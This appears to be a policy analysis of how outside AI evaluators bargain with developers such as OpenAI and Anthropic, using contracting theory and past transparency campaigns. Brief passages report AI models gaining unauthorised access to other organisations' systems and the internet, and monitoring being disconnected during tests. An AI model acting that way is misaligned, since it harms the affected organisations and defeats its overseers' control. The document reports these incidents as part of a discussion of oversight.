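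They also had very different amounts at stake. Fifteen of the first fifty people on the list were at universities, while five worked for Transluce, METR or SecureBio, which have negotiated special access with developers. Most of the fifteen had no embedded placement to lose. Their names could make the letter look impressive, but they could have filled in for very few of a developer's embedded evaluators, so their refusal would hardly have left the developer short of evaluators.

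The theory of critical mass fits the letter's origins fairly well. Transluce, which founded the Forum, supplied three of the first fifty names, and many others followed. This is evidence that a keen organisation can start a public campaign, but not that others would join it in a hold-out.

Broad coalitions don't always settle for the least that everyone accepts. The letter asked for access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, which most signatories could never use. One explanation is that Altman and Amodei had already endorsed something similar, so nobody had to fight to include it. Another is that coalitions lose nothing by asking for more when nobody has promised to act on the demand.

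The letter also made room for different aims, as a package would, by asking companies to embed several organisations across a range of risks and to give broader access to independent researchers who are not embedded. But it served some signatories better than others. It set no minimum for computing power or evaluation length, which matter most to auditors such as those in the fairness experiment, and only referred to AEF-1, which covers both. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. For most evaluators in Africa, a right to employee-level access in San Francisco would be much less useful than a budget for computing.

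Two signatories also helped write the studies that show these differences. Daniel Ho co-wrote the audit experiment, and Robert Trager co-wrote the study of African evaluators. The experiment is slightly at odds with the letter's demand for employee-level access, because it implies that some auditors could do nearly as well with more data and computing power instead. But Ho could reasonably support both, since the letter concerns embedded evaluators and the experiment covers auditors more generally.

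Having a broad range of signatories seems to have made the letter vaguer and less binding, but not less ambitious. Companies could redact passages to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property. A cautious lawyer and a campaigner for openness could both accept that phrase because they would read it differently, so evaluators who depended on developers could sign the same text as professors who didn't.

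The letter also can't show whether a coalition with such different members would hold together under pressure, because signing it committed no one to refuse weaker terms. Eight weeks after it appeared, Transluce, which had done most to start the campaign, announced its pilot at OpenAI on weaker terms than the letter's. No other evaluator is known to have turned down a placement because a developer hadn't met the letter's conditions. Among the stable outcomes in the five-evaluator example, this looks most like the one in which nobody holds out.

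## Separate deals between the developer and single evaluators

Transluce's pilot is a separate deal, an agreement between a developer and one evaluator on terms that differ from the joint demand. Such deals can defeat a demand that every evaluator supports, because each deal brings the developer closer to having all the evaluators it needs and leaves the others with less to gain by holding out.

Economists call this problem contracting with externalities, because a contract between two parties affects people who didn't sign it. Most of the theory is about monopolists and their customers. Nobody appears to have tested it on evaluators, so it applies to them only by analogy.

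### How a monopolist can lock up its customers

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, asked whether a monopolist could keep out a rival by getting customers to promise not to buy from the rival. Sceptics such as Richard Posner and Robert Bork had argued that the monopolist couldn't afford to compensate customers for signing, because a monopoly costs customers more than it earns the seller.

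Rasmusen and colleagues replied that the seller may not have to compensate customers for signing. Suppose there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 to cover its costs. If 86 sign, the rival stays away. A customer who expects 86 others to sign loses nothing by signing, because they expect to face a monopoly anyway. If customers expect nobody else to sign, nobody signs. Both outcomes can be equilibria, although all the customers would be better off if none signed.

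The seller can do even better by approaching customers one at a time. In another of their examples, the seller needs 90 signatures out of 100, earns 10 from each customer if it keeps the rival out, and must pay 14 to any customer whose refusal would matter. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it would earn. But if it pays the first 70, at a cost of 980, it would then be willing to pay 280 for the last 20 signatures, because they would let it earn 300 from the 30 customers who remain. Those 30 know this, so they expect the monopoly to survive whatever they do, and they sign without being paid.

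Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that a seller that can offer customers different terms doesn't have to rely on them failing to coordinate. It can pay some of them well and leave the rest worse off, a strategy economists call divide and conquer.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, had already extended the problem to any party that deals separately with many others. If everyone can see the contracts, the problem comes from their effect on those who refuse, because the dominant party gains by making refusal unattractive. If offers are private, each pair agrees on terms that suit them both and ignores the effect on everyone else.

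### Three evaluators and a developer that needs two

Suppose a developer needs two of three evaluators, X, Y and Z, who jointly demand terms worth 10 to each. The developer offers each one weaker terms worth 4. If at most one evaluator signs, the developer does not have the two it needs and must give the joint terms to those who refused. If two sign, it can ignore the third, who gets 0. The table shows what X receives.

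| What Y and Z do | X refuses the weak terms | X signs the weak terms |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 10 | 4 |
| One signs | 10 | 4 |
| Both sign | 0 | 4 |

The outcomes where all three evaluators refuse and where all three sign are both stable, because none gains by switching alone. Each gets 10 if all refuse but only 4 if all sign.

Which outcome the evaluators reach depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose X thinks that Y and Z will each sign with probability *p*, independently of each other. Signing gives X 4 for certain, and refusing gives it 10(1 − *p*²) on average. X should therefore refuse unless it thinks *p* is above about 77%. If the weak terms were better, X would sign at a lower *p*.

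| Value of the weak terms | X signs if it thinks each of the others is at least this likely to sign |
|---|---|
| 2 | 89% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 8 | 45% |

The developer can also influence the evaluators' expectations without improving its offer. If it announces that Y has signed, X should sign once X thinks Z is at least 60% likely to sign. An early announcement therefore helps the developer even if it doesn't yet have all the evaluators it needs.

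If the evaluators trust one another, the developer can win over two of them with separate deals. Assume that terms worth 1 to an evaluator cost the developer 1, and that the joint demand is worth 10 to each of X, Y and Z, so meeting it would cost 30. If the developer instead offers X and Y terms worth 11 each, both do better by signing, whatever the others do. The developer then secures two evaluators for 22, and Z gets nothing. X and Y get slightly more than they would have from the joint demand, so the separate deal may look like a success.

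The developer saves most when it needs only a small part of the field.

| Evaluators | Evaluators the developer needs | Cost of buying that many at 11 each | Cost of the joint demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 22 | 30 |
| 12 | 4 | 44 | 120 |
| 12 | 10 | 110 | 120 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 120 |

The developer may not have to pay this much if it approaches the evaluators in turn and each can see what the others have done. If X refuses, the developer can still buy Y and Z for 22, so X expects to get 0 and accepts the weak terms. If Y refuses after X has signed, the developer can buy Z for 11, which is cheaper than giving both Y and Z the joint terms for 20, so Y also accepts the weak terms. Z then accepts them because the developer no longer needs it. All three sign for a total of 12. The developer never pays anyone 11, but the evaluators have to believe that it would if one of them refused.

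In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan works out the best divide-and-conquer scheme for a large class of problems, including public goods, when the party offering the contracts (here, the developer) can't count on people expecting one another to sign. The scheme ranks people and makes the first an offer worth accepting whatever the others do. Each later person decides knowing that those ranked earlier will accept.

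The example leaves out the reputation an evaluator could lose by deserting its peers. If X and Y each lost 5 in reputation by signing, the developer would have to offer each of them more than 15, and the two deals would leave it worse off than meeting the joint demand. Evaluators depend on donors and readers who care about their independence, so the loss could be substantial. But outsiders can't easily blame an evaluator for accepting weak terms if they don't know the terms.

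### What happened in experiments

In *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) reproduced the monopolist's problem in a laboratory. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, the buyers faced a stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all cooperate but can each get a smaller, certain payoff alone. Letting the buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely and sellers' offers more generous, even though the buyers' promises weren't binding.

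Talking helped buyers much less when the seller could offer them different terms. When buyers could communicate, sellers responded with divide-and-conquer offers, and unequal offers made exclusion more likely. A seller who expects the buyers to stick together has more reason to pay some of them to leave the group.

In a later experiment, *Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014), Jan Boone, Wieland Müller and Sigrid Suetens compared sellers who approached buyers in turn with sellers who made all their offers at once. Those who approached buyers in turn kept rivals out more often but paid a lot to do so, and buyers were more likely to sign when the payment was higher. The theory instead predicts that buyers who can't prevent exclusion will sign for almost nothing.

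These results suggest that developers would find it harder to get evaluators to sign for nothing than the three-evaluator example implies. Evaluators also know one another and will meet again, so they may be harder to divide than people in a laboratory. However, the September letter put evaluators in the position where buyers fared badly. They could communicate their support for common terms, but developers could still offer each of them something different.

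### Signs of the strategy in the 2026 agreements

The theory suggests what to look for if a developer is using separate deals to divide evaluators.

| Sign | How it would help the developer | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal terms | It pays well only for the evaluators it needs | Present: length, contact with staff and limits on publication differ |
| Terms better than the joint demand for a few evaluators | They sign whatever the others do | Absent: nobody got all the letter's conditions |
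| Secret contracts | Evaluators can't compare offers while negotiating | Partly present: OpenAI and the evaluators described the terms after agreeing them |
| Better terms for early signers | Later evaluators see less point in refusing | No evidence |

OpenAI's agreements look like the result of every evaluator signing weak terms because none expected the others to refuse. OpenAI does not appear to have bought anyone off, and it would not have needed a strategy to get this result, since no evaluator is known to have been holding out.

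An evaluator may settle for less access than it wants, as Apollo Research did. *About Apollo* lists a post of 8 November arguing that evaluators need "persistent, deep access" to verify four claims about scheming. Eight days later, Apollo announced a pilot covering four such claims, with access limited to agreed models and periods.

Anthropic's arrangements in October are closer to divide and conquer. METR got employee-level access, while evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels needed permission to publish. METR was probably the evaluator whose refusal would have hurt Anthropic most. But its long record with developers is an ordinary reason to trust it with more access, and the access didn't stop METR from later criticising Anthropic's public risk report.

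Apollo's December dispute with OpenAI is an example of an evaluator bargaining alone after its contract has started. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, accused Apollo's Alex Meinke of misrepresenting the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo could ask for more.

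Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell how serious the restriction is. Nightingale said in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

METR, Transluce and Goodfire declined to comment or did not respond when TechCrunch asked about the dispute. This is weak evidence that the evaluators were divided, since the three may have known little about Apollo's contract or been unable to discuss their own. But METR and Transluce also had further assessments to negotiate with OpenAI, which gave them a reason to stay out of the dispute.

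### Different tasks and first attempts

In its announcement, OpenAI gave an innocent explanation for the unequal terms, saying that assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro. Goodfire can't study a model's inner workings without access to them, while Transluce mainly needs OpenAI's tests and their results. Goyal and colleagues also found in their experiment that auditors with different tasks benefit from different resources.

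OpenAI divided work among outside testers long before the letter. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the outside assessments it arranged for GPT-5, which covered subjects such as long-running autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI is therefore less likely to have invented the division in 2026 to split the evaluators.

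An evaluator's task can explain which models and records it sees, and perhaps how long it stays, but doesn't easily explain differences in publication rights. Apollo and Transluce will both see unreleased models, according to OpenAI's descriptions quoted by thezvi. Transluce disclosed that it can't publish results about internal-only models, while Apollo has described no such ban. Protection from retaliation doesn't depend on the task either.

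OpenAI's other explanation is that these are first attempts. A short pilot is a sensible way to start when neither side knows how much supervision the assessors will need or which safeguards will work. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would see more models and learn how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. OpenAI also developed its general protocols for embedded assessments with input from the assessors, rather than simply imposing them.

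A pilot can still weaken an evaluator's bargaining position, because the developer can decide whether to offer a longer placement after seeing how cooperative the evaluator was. If OpenAI's follow-up agreements in 2027 give evaluators better publication rights and widen access for those that criticised it, the pilot explanation will look right. If access grows only for evaluators that kept quiet, separate deals will look more like a way to manage evaluators.

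### Published contracts

If evaluators published their contracts, others could ask for the same terms, and readers could see which evaluators had accepted restrictions. Transluce's statement already does some of this, and OpenAI has published protocols and contract excerpts. But these appeared after the evaluators had agreed to their terms, too late to help anyone negotiating in the same round.

Making offers public could also help the developer. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everybody sees the offers, but not when offers are private and recipients hold "passive" beliefs, meaning that an unexpected offer doesn't change what they believe the others were offered. This makes sense partly because a generous offer to X discourages Y and Z only if they know about it.

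The result isn't a good argument for secrecy. Evaluators are unlikely to have passive beliefs, because their field is small and one that received a surprisingly poor offer would probably wonder what its peers had been promised. Even with secret contracts, every evaluator may still sign weak terms. Secrecy also hides those terms from donors and readers, whose disapproval might otherwise deter evaluators from signing. Evaluators could instead publish all the contracts from a round on the same day, so that the developer can't use one early signature to discourage the rest.

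### A best-terms clause

An evaluator could insist on a clause that entitles it to the best terms the developer gives any evaluator. In the three-evaluator example, the developer couldn't then give X and Y terms worth 11 each and sign up Z for 4. But it could still leave Z out, since the clause protects only evaluators that sign a contract. Separate deals would be unprofitable only if the developer had to offer the same terms to every qualified evaluator. It would then give up 33 by offering terms worth 11, so it would do better to meet the joint demand for 30.

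Whether the clause would help depends on why evaluators sign. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied a ban on offering different contracts to different people. The ban reduces contracting if people are keener to sign when others sign, as in the three-evaluator example, but has little or no effect if they are keener to sign when others refuse. The second case resembles free-riding on a demand for publication.

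A best-terms clause can also make a developer less generous. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI for better terms. If three other evaluators are entitled to the same improvement, granting it is four times as burdensome, so OpenAI has more reason to refuse. The clause also allows a developer to give every evaluator equally bad terms.

Evaluators with different tasks don't need identical access, so the clause should cover only terms that make sense for all of them. These could include the right to disclose redactions, the time limit on the developer's review, rules on talking to staff and protection from retaliation. OpenAI's existing protocols for its embedded assessments could serve as a first draft.

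### A minimum that every evaluator insists on

If every evaluator refused terms worth less than 10, the developer could no longer get them all to sign for 4. It could still sign two of them for 22, because terms worth 11 each are above the minimum. The table shows the effect of each remedy in the three-evaluator example, assuming that evaluators keep to the minimum. The developer would accept the joint demand at 30 if it had no option below 30 and couldn't do without evaluators.

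| Remedy | Cost of weak deals with all three | Cost of buying two evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 22 |
| Published contracts | 12 | 22 |
| Best-terms clause for those who sign | 12 | 22 |
| Same terms offered to all three | 12 | 33 |
| Minimum worth 10 | Not possible | 22 |
| Minimum worth 10, and same terms offered to all three | Not possible | 33 |

Only the last combination closes both routes. But leaving Z out matters less when there is a minimum, because X and Y still get terms at least as good as those in the joint demand. A minimum is more useful than a best-terms clause if the aim is reliable public information rather than a place for every evaluator.

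Evaluators might set a lower minimum so that more of them would accept it. A modest minimum, such as one worth 6, would protect them from terms worth 4, but it would also make the full demand harder to win because settling would be more attractive. X would then sign if it thought the others were 63% likely to sign, instead of 77%.

Announcing minimum terms is not enough to make evaluators keep to them, because an evaluator that expects the others to sign weaker terms is better off signing too. AEF-1 doesn't oblige anyone to refuse weaker terms. A conditional pledge would, though it might break competition law. A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring the minimum terms in every developer's contracts with outside evaluators, since no developer could then offer less.

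## What earlier joint demands obtained

No group of outside evaluators is known to have held out against an AI developer, so past cases can't show directly what a hold-out would win. But researchers, campaigners, investors and public officials have repeatedly and jointly asked AI and technology companies for more openness. Almost all of them could only ask, because they controlled nothing the company needed. Their results give a rough idea of what evaluators could expect if they made a joint demand without holding out.

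### Permission to test models and report flaws

In March 2024, a group of academics published an open letter asking AI companies to stop penalising outsiders who test their models in good faith. Eight of them, including Shayne Longpre of MIT and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, explained the request on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Many tests for weaknesses in a model broke the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. A researcher who ran such tests could lose an account or be sued, often with no formal way to appeal.

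The academics wanted companies to offer two safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people whose conduct meets certain conditions. The legal one would protect researchers who followed established rules for reporting vulnerabilities from being sued, and the technical one would protect them from having their accounts suspended. Companies already protected some security research, but usually only research on traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. The academics also published a chart comparing the policies of leading companies.

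OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after receiving an early draft of the proposal. This is one of the clearest cases of a request changing a developer's policy, although the account comes from the people who made the request. OpenAI made the change before the letter was published, so the signatures can't have caused it. A few experts had persuaded the company in private, perhaps helped by the prospect of publication.

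Most other companies do not seem to have followed quickly. A year later, Longpre and a larger group were still asking developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. The evaluators' letter of September 2026 again demanded protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

The larger group made its request in March 2025 as part of a wider plan for reporting flaws in AI systems. Longpre and Appel report in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that 34 people connected with 24 organisations wrote the underlying paper. The organisations included Google, Microsoft and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center. The group proposed the plan because a flaw in one model often exists in similar models, but a researcher who finds it may tell only one developer, or nobody.

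They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal wording that developers could adopt, and rewards for people who find flaws. They also wanted a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Most of the information would therefore go from researchers to developers, the opposite of the direction evaluators wanted in 2026.

It is unclear whether any company changed its practice because of the plan. Some companies now reward people for finding AI flaws. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, credits Meta with a programme covering factors in catastrophic risk. But OpenAI, Google and Meta already paid for reports of security flaws in 2024, so they may just have extended their existing programmes. The plan also asked several kinds of organisation for several things, including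 a new institution that nobody in particular had to fund, so any one company could have ignored it without attracting much attention.

### Publishing whistleblowing policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit hosted by a German whistleblower organisation, made a much narrower request in July 2025. It asked six developers to publish the internal policies that tell staff how to report concerns and how the company will protect them. OpenAI had already done so, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. More than 35 signatories backed the campaign, including legal experts, academics and former employees of AI companies.

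AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, compared the six companies in a table and defined two levels of openness. A company reached the first by publishing its policy and the second, which no developer had reached, by publishing evidence of how well the policy worked, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints. AIWI argued that publishing the policies would not put companies at a competitive disadvantage because they contain no trade secrets, and noted that companies such as Heineken and the bank ABN Amro already published theirs.

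Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, as saying that an AI company sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Koch would not name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, Google's parent, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the document covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing serious risks. Other policies, still private, deal with other misconduct. Anthropic promised to monitor how well the system works, including through external reviews, but did not commit to publishing the results. The policy also appears to cover organisations that evaluate Anthropic's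 models, which would give evaluators some protection from retaliation when they report a breach, though AIWI had not yet established the exact scope.

OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI had reviewed the old version with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It still doesn't publish figures on how the system performs or explain how staff can appeal. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the recommendations.

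Of the five companies that had not published their policies when the campaign began, only Anthropic is known to have published anything in the first six months, and that was only part of what AIWI wanted. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still published no full policy in late January 2026.

California's SB 53 could explain some of this. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says the law requires developers to tell staff about their rights and provide an anonymous way to report dangers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, two weeks after Anthropic published its policy and less than two weeks before the date on OpenAI's new one. OpenAI's policy links to the state's page for whistleblowers. But the law requires companies to inform their employees, not the public, and other leading developers faced the same deadline without publishing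 their policies. The law is probably a better explanation for why the companies were working on their policies than for why Anthropic made one public.

In the month AIWI started its campaign, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also urged Anthropic to match OpenAI. By November Anthropic had told the institute that it planned to share more soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic had also openly supported SB 53. AIWI and the institute probably made publication more likely or quicker, but Anthropic was already inclined to agree.

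OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, nine months before AIWI's campaign. That decision owed more to a public row over agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company than to joint demands.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored AI developers on how much they disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index uses 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company builds, tests and distributes a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. For example, one question in the first two editions was whether a company disclosed the wages it paid to workers who prepared its data. The index resembles a joint demand because the researchers put the same precise requests to every developer, but a small team runs it rather than several organisations.

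| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies prepared reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies prepared reports; researchers searched for the other six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 questions but asked companies to report their own answers. Fourteen of the 19 companies contacted took part, and each disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 questions. If every one of those answers earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, so most of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies directly.

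Some of the new answers were easy for companies to give, such as confirming that they had used no human labour to create training data. But several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training, information that developers now often treat as commercially sensitive. Most companies said nothing about copyrighted training data, outside access to their data, or the effects of their models on society.

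All eight companies that were scored in both editions improved. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained 50 points, and OpenAI gained one.

The fall in 2025 has several explanations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced many of the questions, and some became harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The 2025 index also scored companies such as xAI for the first time, and xAI received only 14 points. The two averages are therefore not strictly comparable.

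Companies also became less cooperative. Anthropic and Mistral prepared reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all lost points, 11 each on average, so the addition of low-scoring companies can't explain the whole decline. Harder questions might account for much of it, but some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

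The same five companies finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking, while IBM, which sells mainly to other businesses, scored 95. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. A public comparison may therefore push leading developers to match one another without giving them a reason to go further. The comparison had no such effect on xAI or the image company Midjourney, which shared last place.

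The index's own effect is hard to determine because companies seldom explain why they disclose something. Bommasani and colleagues describe two studies of other public comparisons that come closer to an answer. In one, Kogen (2022) studied an index that ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, Kogen concluded that this index had clearly influenced companies.

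The other study had a comparison group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems a year after the first tests, all three had reduced the gaps considerably. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had gaps about as large as those the first three had started with. This is good evidence that public criticism of named companies can work. However, fixing such a fault also improves a company's product, which publishing incident logs usually does not.

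### Investors and attorneys general

Investors have organised joint requests too. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that compares companies' social and environmental performance, describes its coalition in *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Since 2022 the coalition has pressed technology companies for stronger policies, oversight and disclosure on the ethical use of AI. It grew from 44 members to 78, made up of 14 civil society groups and 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion.

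Growth on this scale shows that investors find the coalition useful, but not that companies disclose more because of it. The alliance's announcement of its 2025 progress report emphasises membership rather than policies won, and a company that publishes AI principles may also be responding to customers or new laws. The coalition's aims are broad, so a company can satisfy part of them with a general statement. After three years, the alliance began publishing how individual companies had responded to investors, which gives the coalition the public comparison that the campaigns on whistleblowing and transparency had from the beginning.

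The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained far more from OpenAI in 2025, when the company wanted to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI needed them not to object. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions they won in return, including an annual public report on OpenAI's progress towards its mission.

The agreements also preserved the power of the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay models. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the same committee, so evaluators in 2026 are benefiting from an arrangement that state officials protected a year earlier.

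In these cases, only the attorneys general could withhold something a developer badly wanted. Their success is a closer precedent for a hold-out than anything the open letters achieved. But evaluators can't copy their position, because the attorneys general had legal duties to protect charitable assets and could have taken OpenAI to court. They would probably have demanded something even without outside campaigners.

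Not For Private Gain, which had opposed the restructuring, still regards the outcome as a major loss for the public. In September 2026 it listed eight subjects for OpenAI to cover in the first annual report, due around the end of October, because a promise to publish a report does not settle what goes into it. One subject was the committee's part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face breach.

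### Letters after the Hugging Face breach

The letter of 30 July 2026 published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was addressed to President Trump and copied to senior officials, so it made no direct request to OpenAI. The group's president, Brad Carson, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the 15 signatories. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and David Kasten of Palisade Research, whose organisations test AI systems, also signed, but most of the others worked on policy or advocacy.

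The signatories asked the administration to investigate the breach with the support of independent auditors. They wanted to know how it had happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another. They also hoped the findings would lead to rules on disclosing companies' internal capabilities, testing and incidents. They set no deadline. The next day, a separate letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asked Congress to conduct its own investigation.

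METR and Redwood did investigate in August, but by agreement with OpenAI, not on behalf of the government. It is unclear how much the letter influenced the administration. The White House accord two months later did not provide for an investigation of the breach.

On the day the coalition sent the letter, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had already reviewed its past evaluations after learning of OpenAI's incident, so the timing does not show that the letter prompted the disclosure.

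Members of Congress then asked OpenAI directly for the logs in a letter of 10 August, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas. OpenAI replied on 31 August without releasing them. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a deadline of 15 September for full answers. OpenAI had not stated how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet, or addressed reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests.

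In its reply, OpenAI pointed to its own publications and to METR and Redwood's investigation. Casar answered that six days of supervised access for investigators the company had chosen "is not public release". A developer that gives evaluators access can then use it as a reason to refuse publication, so evaluators who want publication could state in their reports that their access was no substitute for it.

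OpenAI had an obvious reason to refuse besides secrecy, because raw logs of a cyberattack can help other attackers and may contain victims' data. Unlike a committee with subpoena power, members of Congress writing on their own authority can't compel a company to answer.

### Lost access at Twitter and Facebook

Researchers who study social media suffered a clearer defeat. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, which outside software used to collect posts. Thousands of studies had relied on it. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of researchers and nonprofits, organised a public letter warning that the change would damage work in the public interest. Twitter replaced free academic access with paid plans, the largest of which reportedly started at about $42,000 a month. Elon Musk had recently bought the company and needed revenue,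 so a protest by people who paid nothing gave it little reason to change course.

Meta announced in March 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. The closure was due in August, less than three months before the US presidential election. The Mozilla Foundation organised a letter with many research and advocacy groups asking Meta to keep the tool until January 2025. The European Commission also opened proceedings against Meta that April, partly over the closure. Meta still shut CrowdTangle on schedule.

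Meta said that its new Content Library gave researchers more complete data, but fewer people qualified for access, and commercial newsrooms generally did not. Critics suspected that Meta wanted to get rid of a tool whose data had often embarrassed it. Under either explanation, Meta would gain from closing the tool, and a request to wait could not change that.

### What the successful requests had in common

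The requests that developers met were mostly specific and easy to meet. OpenAI widened a definition, Anthropic published a document, and companies answered questions on a form. Each of these requests came with a public comparison between companies, although OpenAI changed its safe harbour before that comparison appeared. Requests that required more of developers, such as the one for OpenAI's logs, failed.

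A precise demand that cost little money to meet could still fail. CrowdTangle's defenders made one and lost, but they couldn't embarrass Meta by comparison because no rival platform ran a similar tool. The whistleblowing campaign did have a comparison, yet Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appeared in the same table as Anthropic and still published no full policy. The campaign succeeded with only one of five companies, so even this combination did not reliably work.

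The evidence that setting a deadline helps is even weaker. A deadline puts pressure on a company only if missing it has consequences. Neither the 2024 letter nor the whistleblowing campaign is known to have won anything by setting its own deadline. The useful dates were external, such as when SB 53 took effect. The requests to OpenAI about its logs and to Meta about CrowdTangle both set deadlines, and both failed.

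A company's attitude seems to matter more than the design of the request. OpenAI accepted a researchers' draft without a public fight, and Anthropic had already told others that it meant to publish. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes such results partly to the staff of AI companies. He argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that many employees want to do the right thing, and that companies fear losing them if they come to see their employer as the villain. This would help explain why campaigns obtain more from companies that recruit by promising safety, and it also means that they obtain least from the developers the public knows least about.

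The number of people asking appears to matter little, which is encouraging for a small group of evaluators. Seven researchers wrote the 2024 edition of the index, in which 14 companies disclosed something new, while hundreds of people and groups could not keep Twitter's data or CrowdTangle open. But five of the seven had also helped write the Knight Institute post, and Longpre also co-wrote the call for flaw reporting, so these campaigns partly reflect the skill and contacts of the same few people. All of them worked at universities and had no embedded placement to protect.

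Companies can take back what they grant voluntarily, as AI21 Labs did. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or cancelled promises to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents, although the company had supported SB 53. Evaluators who win a concession may have to defend it every year unless it is written into a contract or a law.

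### Campaigns that nobody hears about

A search for past campaigns will find those that left a public letter, a website or a news story. Private requests that a developer never answers usually leave no trace. A group may keep quiet to protect its relationship with the developer, as AIWI did when it declined to name the company that threatened it. Evaluators under non-disclosure agreements may not be free to say that they asked.

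The public record can misstate how often joint requests succeed, because some outcomes stay private. Suppose companies grant ten of 40 joint requests, a success rate of 25%. If all ten successes but only ten of the 30 failures become public, the success rate will appear to be 50%. Some successes stay private too, because a company may agree to a request on condition that nobody publicizes it. If only five successes became public, along with the same ten failures, the apparent rate would be one in three, which is still too high. It would be too low if successes were more likely than failures to stay private.

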